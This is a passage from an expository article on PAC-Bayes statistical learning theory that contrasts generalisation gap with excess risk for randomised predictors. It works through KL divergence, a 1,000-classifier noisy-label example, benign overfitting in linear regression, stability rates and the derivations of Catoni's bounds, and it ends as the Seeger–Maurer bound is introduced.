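# Excess Risk and the Generalisation Gap: Two Kinds of Guarantee for Randomised Predictors

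## Randomised predictors and what their bounds measure

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory that gives upper bounds on the error of randomised predictors on new data. An ordinary learning algorithm uses training data to choose one prediction rule, whereas a randomised predictor starts with a probability distribution over many rules, fits that distribution to the data, and draws a rule from it. The name combines "probably approximately correct", an older label for such guarantees, with Bayesian statistics, from which the theory borrows some vocabulary. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, after related work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson, and the French mathematician Olivier Catoni developed the theory further in the following decade.

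Some bounds limit the generalisation gap, which is a predictor's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Others limit the excess risk, which is the predictor's error on new data minus that of the best rule available.

### The learning problem

In supervised learning, a learner receives n examples, each an input X with a label Y, and must predict the labels of new inputs. The standard assumption is that all examples, old and new, come independently from one unknown probability distribution. The learner fixes in advance a class of candidate rules, called hypotheses, indexed by a parameter θ. In a linear model θ is the vector of coefficients, and in a neural network it is the list of weights. A loss function scores each prediction. For classification the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The basic theory requires the loss to lie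 between 0 and some constant C. Squared error also meets this condition if predictions and labels stay within a fixed range.

The risk R(θ) is the expected loss of hypothesis θ on a new example, which we cannot compute because the distribution is unknown. The empirical risk r(θ) is the average loss of θ on the n training examples, which we can compute from the data. For a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive, r(θ) is an unbiased estimate of R(θ). But when the hypothesis is chosen using the data, its risk is no longer the expectation of its empirical risk, because the choice and the empirical risk depend on the same sample, as Catoni (2007) points out in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*. Relating the two then requires some control over the difference between r and R across many hypotheses at once.

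The best hypothesis θ* is one with the smallest risk in the class, and R* is its risk. Empirical risk minimisation, a common method, returns the hypothesis with the smallest empirical risk, which may not be θ*. R* need not be small either. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) distinguishes the realisable setting, in which some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, from the agnostic setting, which does not assume this. In the realisable setting R* = 0, so risk and excess risk coincide, but most applications are not realisable.

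### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions over the hypotheses, a prior π that must be fixed without using the training data and a posterior ρ that may depend on the data in any way.

The Bayesian terms "prior" and "posterior" are slightly misleading here. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, remarks that the prior need not reflect prior beliefs, and *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) warns against confusing either distribution with its Bayesian counterpart, because no likelihood connects them. The prior serves as a reference point, and the posterior is whatever distribution the algorithm produces. The theory focuses mostly on the Gibbs posterior, which weights hypotheses by an exponential of minus their empirical risk.

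The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_{θ∼ρ} [ log( ρ(θ) / π(θ) ) ],

with natural logarithms throughout. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If the posterior puts weight where the prior has none, it is infinite.

Take a class of M hypotheses, a uniform prior that gives each of them probability 1/M, and a posterior that puts all its weight on a single hypothesis θ₀. The expectation then has one term:

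KL(ρ‖π) = 1 · log( 1 / (1/M) ) = log M.

With a uniform prior over M hypotheses, a posterior that puts all its weight on one of them has divergence log M, which is about 6.9 for a thousand hypotheses and 13.8 for a million. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes log M as the penalty for learning which of M predictors is the best. A posterior that spreads its weight evenly over k of the M hypotheses has divergence log(M/k), which falls to zero when k = M and the data have changed nothing. With a non-uniform prior π, the divergence for a posterior concentrated on θ₀ is log(1/π(θ₀)). Since the prior's probabilities sum to one, it can reduce the penalty for some hypotheses only by increasing it for others.

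This calculation also shows why the theory wants randomised predictors in the first place. In a continuous class, such as all weight vectors of a neural network, a smooth prior gives any single vector probability zero, and a point mass on it has infinite divergence. The posterior has to keep some width. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, and a Gaussian posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

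‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) [ s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

Shrinking s towards zero sends the logarithm to infinity, though slowly. The cost of precision is roughly d log(σ/s).

### Three predictors from one posterior

Once an algorithm has produced a posterior, there are several ways to predict with it, and they do not have the same risk.

One way to predict with a posterior ρ is to draw a fresh hypothesis for every prediction. In classification this is called the Gibbs classifier, which can use any posterior, not just the Gibbs posterior. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) notes that it may give the same input different labels if the input is presented twice. The risk of the fresh-draw predictor is exactly the average risk under the posterior, E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)], which most PAC-Bayes bounds control.

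People who deploy a model rarely want it to draw a new hypothesis for each prediction. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should receive a single, reproducible answer. One fix is to draw a single hypothesis and keep it. Its risk then depends on the draw as well as on the posterior, because a distribution with low average risk can still contain some bad hypotheses. Single-draw bounds, also called disintegrated bounds, address this case. The basic version replaces the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of ρ to π under ρ, with the log ratio at the hypothesis drawn. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) ranks single-draw bounds as the hardest to obtain.

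The remaining option is to average the predictions of all hypotheses under the posterior. If the loss is convex in the prediction, Jensen's inequality makes the risk of the average at most the average risk, so any bound on the latter carries over. For squared error the saving is exactly the variance of the predictions under ρ, averaged over inputs. In classification, averaging means a weighted majority vote, and the 0-1 loss is not convex. What survives is a factor of two. The vote can go wrong on an example only if at least half of the posterior weight is wrong there, and from this Markov's inequality gives

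risk of the majority vote ≤ 2 · E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)].

The vote's risk can be nearly twice the average risk. If 51% of the weight is wrong on a fifth of the examples and none is wrong elsewhere, the average risk is 0.102 and the vote's risk is 0.2. The vote can also do much better than the average. If slightly under half of the weight is wrong on every example, the vote makes no errors, while the Gibbs classifier is wrong almost half the time. A bound on the average risk is therefore a loose guide to the vote's risk, and it does not reflect the benefit of combining hypotheses that err on different examples.

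With neural networks, one can also average the weights instead of the predictions and use the single resulting network. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports test errors for this posterior-mean network, the ensemble and the randomised predictor. The PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to the randomised predictor.

### The gap and the excess risk

Both quantities start from the average risk under the posterior and subtract something from it:

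generalisation gap = E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)]

excess risk = E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R*

The generalisation gap measures how far the training error falls below the expected error on new examples. It can be negative when the training sample is harder than average. Excess risk measures how much the risk increases when the learner uses ρ instead of θ*. It is never negative, because no hypothesis in the class has risk below R*. It equals the expected relative loss, which is the loss of θ minus the loss of θ* on the same example.

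Excess risk is never negative, so a bound on its average is useful even to someone who keeps a single draw. If the average excess risk is 0.01, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of drawing a hypothesis with excess risk of 0.1 or more is at most one in ten. The same argument fails for the generalisation gap, because large positive and negative values can cancel in the average.

Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk*, treat excess risk and the generalisation gap as the main concepts of learning theory, and observe that the link between them is direct for empirical risk minimisation but less simple for other methods. Terminology varies between papers. Alquier and van Erven both use "generalisation error" for the risk R itself, whereas *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) uses it for the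 gap. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, uses "regret" as another name for excess risk.

There is a further ambiguity in "excess risk": excess over what? R* is the smallest risk in the chosen class. The best conceivable predictor, free to be any function of the input, may do better. Its risk is the Bayes risk, and the distance from there to R* is the approximation error. The risk of any hypothesis then splits into three parts:

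R(θ) = [R(θ) − R*] + [R* − Bayes risk] + Bayes risk.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) and *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) use "excess" for the first two parts together and call the first part alone estimation error. Here, excess risk means only the first part, the excess over the class. The parts have different remedies. Suppose that a linear classifier has risk 0.27, the best linear classifier has 0.25, and the best possible rule has 0.20. More data can remove at most the 0.02 of excess risk. Reducing the 0.05 of approximation error requires a larger class, which usually makes θ* harder to find. The remaining 0.20 is noise in the labels, and nothing removes it. A bound on excess risk therefore does not rule out poor predictions if the class itself is poor.

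### With high probability, and in expectation

The training sample is random, and an unlucky one can lead any method to produce a bad predictor. So every bound needs a description of which samples it covers.

A high-probability bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the training sample. With ε = 0.05, if many researchers each collected their own sample and applied the bound, it would in the long run be true for at least 95% of them. For any one researcher it is either true or false, and the researcher cannot tell which from the data. In a single-draw bound, the probability also covers the draw of the hypothesis. Smaller values of ε give safer but larger bounds. The increase is usually modest because ε enters through log(1/ε). Cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises that term from 3.0 to 7.6.

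The standard PAC-Bayes bounds hold, with probability at least 1 − ε, for all posteriors simultaneously. The learner can therefore look at the data, try many posteriors and keep the one with the best bound, and the guarantee still holds. A bound proved for one posterior at a time would not allow that search.

A bound in expectation controls the average over all training samples but does not guarantee anything about a particular one. Alquier uses this form for much of his tutorial because the proofs are shorter. Van der Laan shows how to convert a high-probability bound into one in expectation by integrating over the failure probability ε. The reverse is harder. Markov's inequality turns a bound on expected excess risk into a high-probability bound, but with a factor of 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), so ε = 0.05 multiplies the bound by twenty. Sometimes a much better high-probability bound is impossible.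 In *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) derived a family of expectation bounds on the gap and gave an example that rules out equally good high-probability versions. Even when the expectation bound shrinks like 1/√n, a general high-probability version with logarithmic dependence on ε cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/log n.

### An example with 1,000 classifiers

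A small classification problem illustrates these definitions. Each input has a correct label, 0 or 1. In both training and new data, the recorded label is flipped with probability 0.2, independently of everything else. The learner has n = 10,000 training examples and a class of M = 1,000 classifiers, one of which always gives the correct label. The prior is uniform, so a posterior that puts all its mass on one classifier has a KL divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the prior.

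Let d be the fraction of inputs on which a classifier disagrees with the correct labels. It then errs against the recorded label in two ways: it is wrong and the label is intact, with probability 0.8d, or it is right and the label is flipped, with probability 0.2(1 − d). Adding these gives

R(θ) = 0.2 + 0.6d,

a case of the general formula that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives for labels flipped at random. The noise compresses the differences between classifiers but keeps their order.

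| Disagreement d | Risk R(θ) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

So θ* is the classifier with d = 0, and R* = 0.2. No predictor of any kind can do better, because the flips are unpredictable, so the approximation error is zero. The learner is given neither θ* nor R*.

Suppose that the posterior puts weight 0.6 on θ* and 0.4 on a classifier with d = 0.1. Its KL divergence from the prior is about 6.2. Drawing a new classifier for each prediction gives a risk of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.224, which is an excess risk of 0.024. Drawing one classifier and using it for every prediction gives a risk of 0.20 with probability 0.6 and 0.26 with probability 0.4. The majority vote always matches θ*, so its risk is 0.20. The generalisation gap depends on the sample. If θ* errs on 1,960 of the training examples and the other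 classifier on 2,570, the average empirical risk is 0.2204 and the gap is 0.0036, less than a sixth of the excess risk.

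## How the generalisation gap and excess risk come apart

In the example with 1,000 classifiers, the posterior has a generalisation gap of 0.0036 and an excess risk of 0.024. To find where the rest of the excess risk comes from, take its definition, then add and subtract the posterior's average empirical risk and the empirical risk of θ*:

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R* = ( E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] ) + ( E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] − r(θ*) ) + ( r(θ*) − R* ).

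This holds for every posterior and every sample, with no assumption about the loss.

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is the posterior's training loss minus that of θ*. It is negative when the posterior fits the training data better than θ* does, usually because it has fitted some noise. The third bracket is positive when the sample is harder than average for θ*. It does not depend on ρ, so no learning algorithm can change it, and its expected value is zero because θ* does not depend on the data.

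In the example, θ* errs on 1,960 of the 10,000 training examples, so r(θ*) = 0.196, and the three brackets are

0.0036 + 0.0244 − 0.0040 = 0.024.

Almost all of the excess risk comes from the second bracket, because the posterior gives weight 0.4 to an inferior classifier that also does worse on the training data. The learner cannot do this calculation because it does not know which classifier is θ*. Any method for estimating excess risk from data must therefore work without knowing θ*.

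Averaging over samples removes the third bracket. Expected excess risk is then the expected gap plus the expected value of the second bracket. An empirical risk minimiser never has higher empirical risk than θ*, so its second bracket is never positive, and

expected excess risk ≤ expected gap.

The two sides of the inequality differ by the average amount by which the minimiser's training error is lower than that of θ*. The inequality can fail on a single sample. If θ* misclassifies 2,040 training examples and every other classifier misclassifies more, the minimiser is θ*, the excess risk is zero and the gap is −0.004.

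Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, divide excess risk differently. They compare the learner's empirical risk with the smallest empirical risk in the class instead of with r(θ*), and call the difference the optimisation error. It is zero for an empirical risk minimiser, and optimisation theory bounds it from above for many other algorithms. The rest of the excess risk is a "statistical error", which combines the gap with the minimiser's advantage over θ* on the training data. The three-bracket version separates these, which makes it easier to build cases where the gap is large and the excess risk is close to zero, or the reverse.

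### A small gap with a large excess risk

Suppose each of the other 999 classifiers in the example labels every input by a fair coin flip, made once and then fixed. Each classifier disagrees with the correct labels on about half of the inputs, so its risk is about 0.5. If a learner ignores the data and keeps the uniform prior as its posterior, the KL divergence is zero, the average risk is 0.4997, and the excess risk is about 0.3.

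The gap is close to zero. The posterior does not depend on the sample, so its average empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of its average risk. The estimate is also very precise, because about half of the classifiers are wrong on any example, whatever the label. The average empirical risk typically differs from 0.4997 by about 0.0002. Nearly all of the 0.3 therefore comes from the second bracket of the identity.

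The learner can see a training error of 0.5 but cannot tell from it whether a better classifier exists. If the recorded labels were fair coin flips, 0.5 would be the best possible risk. Alquier makes the same point with a guarantee that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability 0.99. The guarantee does not show whether more data would improve on 0.12 or whether 0.12 is already the best achievable in the class.

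Milder versions of this are common. A Gibbs posterior with a small inverse temperature λ stays close to the prior, which keeps the gap small but can leave the second bracket large. Ridge regression involves a similar trade-off. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) point out in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* that its penalty on large coefficients makes the fitted rule less sensitive to individual training examples but raises its empirical risk.

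### A large gap with no excess risk

In the opposite case, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so no two coincide and any finite set of them has probability zero. The class now contains all classifiers, and the smallest risk is still 0.2. We take the optimal classifier and change it only at the training inputs, where it now outputs the recorded labels, including the flipped ones.

The patched classifier has zero training error. A new input almost surely differs from every training input, so the risk is still 0.2. The gap is therefore 0.2 and the excess risk is zero. On a sample where the original θ* has empirical risk 0.196, the identity becomes 0.2 − 0.196 − 0.004 = 0.

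Any valid upper bound on this classifier's generalisation gap must be at least 0.2, so no such bound can show that the classifier is optimal. A PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous here, because a point mass on the patched classifier has infinite KL divergence from any prior chosen before seeing the data.

The same class contains a classifier that outputs the recorded labels at the training inputs and the wrong label everywhere else. Its training error is also zero, but its risk is 0.8 and its excess risk is 0.6. Both classifiers minimise the empirical risk, so an analysis that distinguishes them must depend on which of the many perfect fits an algorithm selects.

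### Benign overfitting in linear regression

The patched classifier is artificial, since building it requires knowing the optimal one, but practical algorithms can behave similarly. Deep networks trained until they fit every label, including deliberately corrupted ones, still predict reasonably well on new data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied this in perhaps the simplest setting where it can occur, linear regression with squared error and more parameters than examples.

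Many coefficient vectors then fit the training labels exactly. Bartlett and colleagues chose the one with the smallest Euclidean length, the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent also reaches when it starts from zero. Its training error is zero, so its generalisation gap equals its risk, which is at least σ² when the labels have noise of variance σ². Overfitting is benign if the excess risk still tends to zero.

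Whether this happens depends mainly on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. Two effective ranks measure what remains after the first k directions:

u_k = ( Σ_{i>k} μ_i ) / μ_{k+1},  v_k = ( Σ_{i>k} μ_i )² / Σ_{i>k} μ_i².

If m equal eigenvalues remain, both are equal to m, and unequal eigenvalues make them smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which u_k is at least a constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds which show that label noise contributes, up to constants and a confidence factor,

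σ² ( k*/n + n/v_{k*} )

to the excess risk. A further term, for the distortion of the true signal, is small when u₀ is small compared with n. They accordingly call a sequence of problems benign if u₀/n, k*/n and n/v_{k*} all tend to zero.

A simple case shows the mechanism. Let the inputs have k directions of variance 1, which contain the signal, and m further directions of small variance τ. With n = 10,000, k = 10, m = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.0001, we get k* = 10 and v_{k*} = m, provided the constant in the definition of k* is not above 100. The noise contribution is then of order σ²(0.001 + 0.01). The first number is the usual cost of estimating ten coefficients from 10,000 examples. The second is the cost of fitting the noise, and a rough calculation explains it. Within the m small directions, every input has squared length of about mτ, while the inner product of two different inputs has variance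 mτ², so the inputs are nearly orthogonal. To absorb the noise ξ_i in label i, the interpolator adds roughly ξ_i/(mτ) times the i-th input to its coefficients. The n additions together change the prediction at a new input by an amount with variance

n · σ² · mτ² / (mτ)² = σ² n/m.

When m is a hundred times n, the noise that the interpolator has fitted barely affects its predictions on new data, but the generalisation gap is still about σ².

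Benign overfitting requires many more unimportant directions than examples. The total variance of these directions, mτ, must be small compared with n, and they must have similar variances or be far more numerous still. For Gaussian inputs, if the number of parameters equals n and all directions have equal variance, the excess risk of the interpolator is at least a constant multiple of σ². In infinite dimensions with a fixed covariance, benign overfitting is rare. Among eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) log^(−β)(k+1), only α = 1 with β > 1 allows it. It is much easier to obtain when the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. Even if the eigenvalues then decay exponentially, adding the same small variance to every direction is enough, as long as the total added is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

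Bartlett and colleagues left the extension to deep networks as an open problem. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models in a high-dimensional space, but those models violate the assumption that the inputs are linear transformations of independent components.

*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) lists later analyses of classification, kernel methods and neural networks, along with a 2022 result by Ohad Shamir that benign overfitting depends delicately on the problem. It also shows that, in the linear case, changing the covariance in some directions can make benign interpolation harmful only if the number of those directions is proportional to n. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all existing results for neural networks require the dimension of the data to be much larger than the number of examples, and studies data of fixed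 dimension instead.

The choice of norm also matters, because modern optimisers such as Adam do not always tend towards the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the theory to interpolators that minimise the ℓ_p norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coefficients. For the Euclidean norm, p = 2, the paper's conditions on the small directions reduce to mτ ≪ n ≪ m, which matches the earlier theory. As p falls towards 1, the conditions require many more small directions. At p = 1.5, n must be well below m^(2/3), so the million directions in the example above would not be enough for 10,000 examples.

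Benign overfitting can fail at p = 1. It was known to occur there with suitable Gaussian inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir constructed a problem with random-sign inputs in which, with probability at least one in five, the excess risk is at least σ² log n / 9, a bound that grows with the sample size n. In their construction the interpolator minimises the largest residual on the signal coordinate instead of the average squared residual, so a few extreme noise values determine the fit. The construction needs a dimension exponential in n, so it shows the limits of Gaussian theory more than it describes ordinary data.

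### Why the two can shrink at different rates

An algorithm can have a generalisation gap of 0.2 and an excess risk of zero only if it fits noise. A subtler difference between the two quantities also affects well-behaved algorithms.

Return to the 1,000 classifiers and imagine a learner that always outputs θ*. Its excess risk is zero. Its gap is R* − r(θ*), which depends on how many labels the noise happened to flip in the training sample. Each loss is 1 with probability 0.2, so it has variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and r(θ*) fluctuates around R* with standard deviation

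√(0.16/n) = 0.4/100 = 0.004.

Better learning cannot reduce this, because the learner is already perfect. A high-probability bound on the gap must include it, so the bound cannot shrink faster than 1/√n.

Comparing two hypotheses on the same data is much less noisy. If a classifier disagrees with θ* on a fraction d of inputs, their losses differ only on those inputs, so the effect of flipped labels cancels on the rest. The relative loss is +1 with probability 0.8d, −1 with probability 0.2d, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the excess risk, 0.6d, and its variance is at most d.

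| Disagreement d | Excess risk | Standard deviation of r(θ) | Standard deviation of r(θ) − r(θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0600 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 |
| 0.05 | 0.0300 | 0.0042 | 0.0022 |
| 0.01 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0040 | 0.0003 |

As a classifier gets closer to θ*, the noise in its empirical risk stays near 0.004, but the noise in the difference between its empirical risk and that of θ* falls towards zero.

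This lets an empirical risk minimiser find θ*, or something very close to it, with surprising precision. To match or beat θ* on the training data, a classifier with disagreement d needs the noise to have flipped at least half of the labels where the two disagree. If Z is the relative loss, then the expected value of 2^(−Z) is 1 − d + d(0.8/2 + 0.2 × 2) = 1 − 0.2d. Markov's inequality, applied to the product of these factors over the n examples, bounds the probability that the classifier ties or wins by

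(1 − 0.2d)^n ≤ exp(−0.2nd).

Adding up this probability over at most 1,000 classifiers shows that, with probability at least 0.95, the minimiser has disagreement below 5 log(20,000)/n, which is about 0.005. Its excess risk is then below 0.003, which is less than the standard deviation of the gap. With a million examples, a hundred times as many, the excess-risk bound falls by a factor of 100 to 0.00003, while the standard deviation of the gap falls only by a factor of 10, to 0.0004.

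The argument works because the variance of the relative loss shrinks in proportion to the excess risk. The Bernstein condition is the general form of this property. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes the same contrast for PAC-Bayes bounds, which have a rate of 1/√n for bounded losses in general and 1/n under a condition of this type.

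The theory of algorithmic stability gives matching upper and lower bounds for the gap. An algorithm is uniformly γ-stable if replacing one training example changes the loss of its output, on any example, by at most γ. For losses between 0 and C, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that with probability at least 1 − ε the gap is at most a constant times

γ log(1/ε) + C √( log(1/ε)/n ),

and that no bound for all γ-stable algorithms can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) had already constructed a problem where the gap is of order γ + C/√n with constant probability. The second term remains when γ = 0, which is the case of an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same rule.

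Excess risk avoids that term. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy showed that under the Bernstein condition a stable empirical risk minimiser can have excess risk of order (log n)/n with high probability. Their main application is to losses that are Lipschitz (they change at a limited rate) and strongly convex (they curve upwards at least as much as a fixed parabola). This nearly settled a question from 2009. A 1/n bound on the expected excess risk was already available, but its high-probability version had a factor of 1/ε. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen have since removed the log n factor.

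The gap can be smaller than order 1/√n. Under the 0-1 loss, the fluctuation of r(θ*) has variance R*(1 − R*)/n, so it vanishes when the best hypothesis makes no errors. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy give a bound for stable algorithms in which the 1/√n term disappears when the empirical risk is close to zero.

### The expected gap in least squares

The fluctuation argument applies to a single sample. Averaged over samples, r(θ*) − R* is zero, and the generalisation gap can be as small as 1/n even when the labels are noisy.

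Least-squares regression gives an exact example. Fix n inputs with d linearly independent features, and let each label be a linear function of the features plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². In this fixed-design setting, "new data" means fresh labels at the same inputs. Least squares projects the vector of labels onto a space of dimension d. The projection retains d of the n dimensions of noise, which become errors in the fitted values, and the other n − d dimensions remain as residuals. Lecture notes from the University of Würzburg give the resulting averages:

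expected empirical risk = σ² − σ²d/n

expected risk = σ² + σ²d/n.

The best linear rule has risk σ², so the expected excess risk is σ²d/n. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) gives the same formula. The expected gap is twice as large, 2σ²d/n. The terms of the three-bracket identity have expected values 2σ²d/n, −σ²d/n and 0. Fitting the noise raises the risk and lowers the training error by the same amount, and the gap includes both changes.

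*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts that Bradley Efron called this expected gap "optimism", because it measures how much the training error underestimates prediction error on average. For any prediction rule under squared error with fixed inputs, Efron's formula gives the expected gap as 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each label and its fitted value. For least squares, the covariances add up to σ²d.

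For a rule that fits every label exactly, each covariance is σ², so the expected gap is 2σ² and the expected excess risk is σ². At a training input, the rule predicts the old noisy label, and a fresh label there has its own noise. These values are compatible with benign overfitting, which concerns new random inputs rather than fresh labels at the training inputs. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that an interpolator's excess error can tend to zero at new random inputs while staying at σ² at the training inputs. Fixed-design calculations predict performance on new inputs well for smooth rules in low dimensions, but poorly for interpolators.

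Even in ordinary least squares, a small expected gap does not guarantee a small gap on a given sample. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and Gaussian noise with σ² = 1, the expected excess risk is 0.001 and the expected gap is 0.002. But the empirical risk of the best rule, the average of 10,000 squared noise terms, has a standard deviation of √(2/n) ≈ 0.014. On a typical sample, the gap is therefore several times larger in absolute value than its expected value, and almost as likely to be negative as positive.

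## Bounds on the gap that can be computed from the training data

A learner cannot compute a posterior's generalisation gap from the training data, because the gap depends on the true risk. But the learner can compute a number that the gap exceeds only with small probability. Adding this number to the average training error gives an upper bound on the risk, often called a risk certificate. Almost all PAC-Bayes certificates come from one argument, which bounds the gap for hypotheses drawn from the prior and then uses that result to bound the gap for the posterior.

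### Catoni's simple bound

The simplest version is due to Catoni, and Alquier gives a full proof in four steps. Losses lie between 0 and C, and λ is a positive number fixed before the data are observed.

Start with a single hypothesis θ, also fixed in advance. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent losses, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it can fall below R(θ):

E_S[ exp( λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) ),

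where E_S is the expectation over training samples. The exponential gives large gaps a heavy weight, so its expectation can be small only if large gaps are rare.

The inequality holds for every fixed hypothesis, so it also holds on average over hypotheses drawn from the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the data, we can swap the order of the two averages:

E_S[ E_{θ∼π} exp( λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) ).

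If the prior depended on the sample, this step would fail.

The learner, however, draws hypotheses from a posterior. The Donsker–Varadhan formula connects the two distributions. For any bounded function h of θ,

log E_{θ∼π}[ exp h(θ) ] = max over ρ of { E_{θ∼ρ}[h(θ)] − KL(ρ‖π) }.

To prove it, let π_h be the distribution proportional to exp(h(θ)) π(θ). Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

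KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_{θ∼ρ}[h(θ)] + log E_{θ∼π}[ exp h(θ) ].

The left side is never negative and is zero only when ρ = π_h, which is exactly what the formula asserts. This step is known as a change of measure, because it bounds an average under ρ using an average under π. With h = λ(R − r), it shows that every posterior satisfies

λ E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ) − r(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log E_{θ∼π} exp( λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) ).

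The last term varies with the sample but does not involve ρ. Markov's inequality finishes the proof: a non-negative quantity is at least 1/ε times its expectation with probability at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε the last term is at most λ²C²/(8n) + log(1/ε). Dividing by λ gives

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] ≤ E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε) )/λ.

The bound holds simultaneously for all posteriors because the proof applies Markov's inequality only once, to a quantity that does not depend on the posterior.

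### Choosing the posterior and λ

For a fixed λ, the posterior affects the bound only through its average empirical risk plus KL(ρ‖π)/λ. The Donsker–Varadhan formula with h = −λr shows that the Gibbs posterior minimises this sum, and that the minimum is

−(1/λ) log E_{θ∼π}[ exp(−λ r(θ)) ].

Gibbs posteriors can be hard to sample from, so a learner may prefer to search only among Gaussian distributions. The resulting bound is larger but still valid, and ordinary optimisation methods can minimise it.

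The inverse temperature λ balances two costs, since the term λC²/(8n) grows with λ and the KL term shrinks. With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, a point mass has divergence log M. The best λ is then √(8n log(M/ε))/C, and the bound becomes

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + C √( log(M/ε)/(2n) ).

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis separately and adding up the failure probabilities gives the same bound, so using the more general method does not loosen the bound here. In the example with 1,000 classifiers and n = 10,000, the best λ at 95% confidence is about 890. For a classifier with empirical error 0.2, the certificate is 0.2 + √(log(20,000)/20,000) ≈ 0.222.

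The best λ usually depends on the posterior, and therefore on the data, which the proof does not allow. A common remedy is to fix a grid of k values in advance and split ε equally among them, which changes log(1/ε) to log(k/ε). For example, there are ten powers of e between 1 and 10,000, so searching over them adds only log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the numerator.

### A sharper form for error rates

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a bounded loss can have. For the 0-1 loss that is 0.25, but a classifier with risk 0.2 has variance 0.16, and one with risk near zero has almost none. Catoni removed this waste in the 2007 monograph by keeping the exact expectation. Under the 0-1 loss the number of training errors has a binomial distribution, so

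E_S[ exp(−λ r(θ)) ] = ( 1 − R(θ)(1 − e^(−λ/n)) )^n = exp( −λ Φ_{λ/n}(R(θ)) ),

where Φ_a(p) = −(1/a) log( 1 − p(1 − e^(−a)) ).

The rest of the proof works as before, with Φ_{λ/n}(R) − r in place of R − r. Since Φ_a is convex and increasing, Jensen's inequality moves the average over ρ inside it. The result, again for every posterior at once, is

E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] ≤ Φ⁻¹_{λ/n}( E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε) )/λ ),

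with Φ⁻¹_a(q) = (1 − e^(−aq)) / (1 − e^(−a)).

Catoni illustrates this with a single hypothesis fixed in advance, so there is no KL term. With n = 1,000, empirical error 0.2 and confidence 0.99, its risk is at most 0.2402, for λ = 234, compared with 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed hypothesis, the value of λ that makes the inequality strictest depends on the true risk and not on the sample. The inequality therefore holds for all λ at once, and optimising λ requires no correction to the bound.

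### The Seeger–Maurer bound

Matthias Seeger and John Langford proved a bound with no λ in it, and Andreas Maurer later improved it slightly. It compares the two error rates using the KL divergence between coin flips with probabilities q and p:

kl(q|p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

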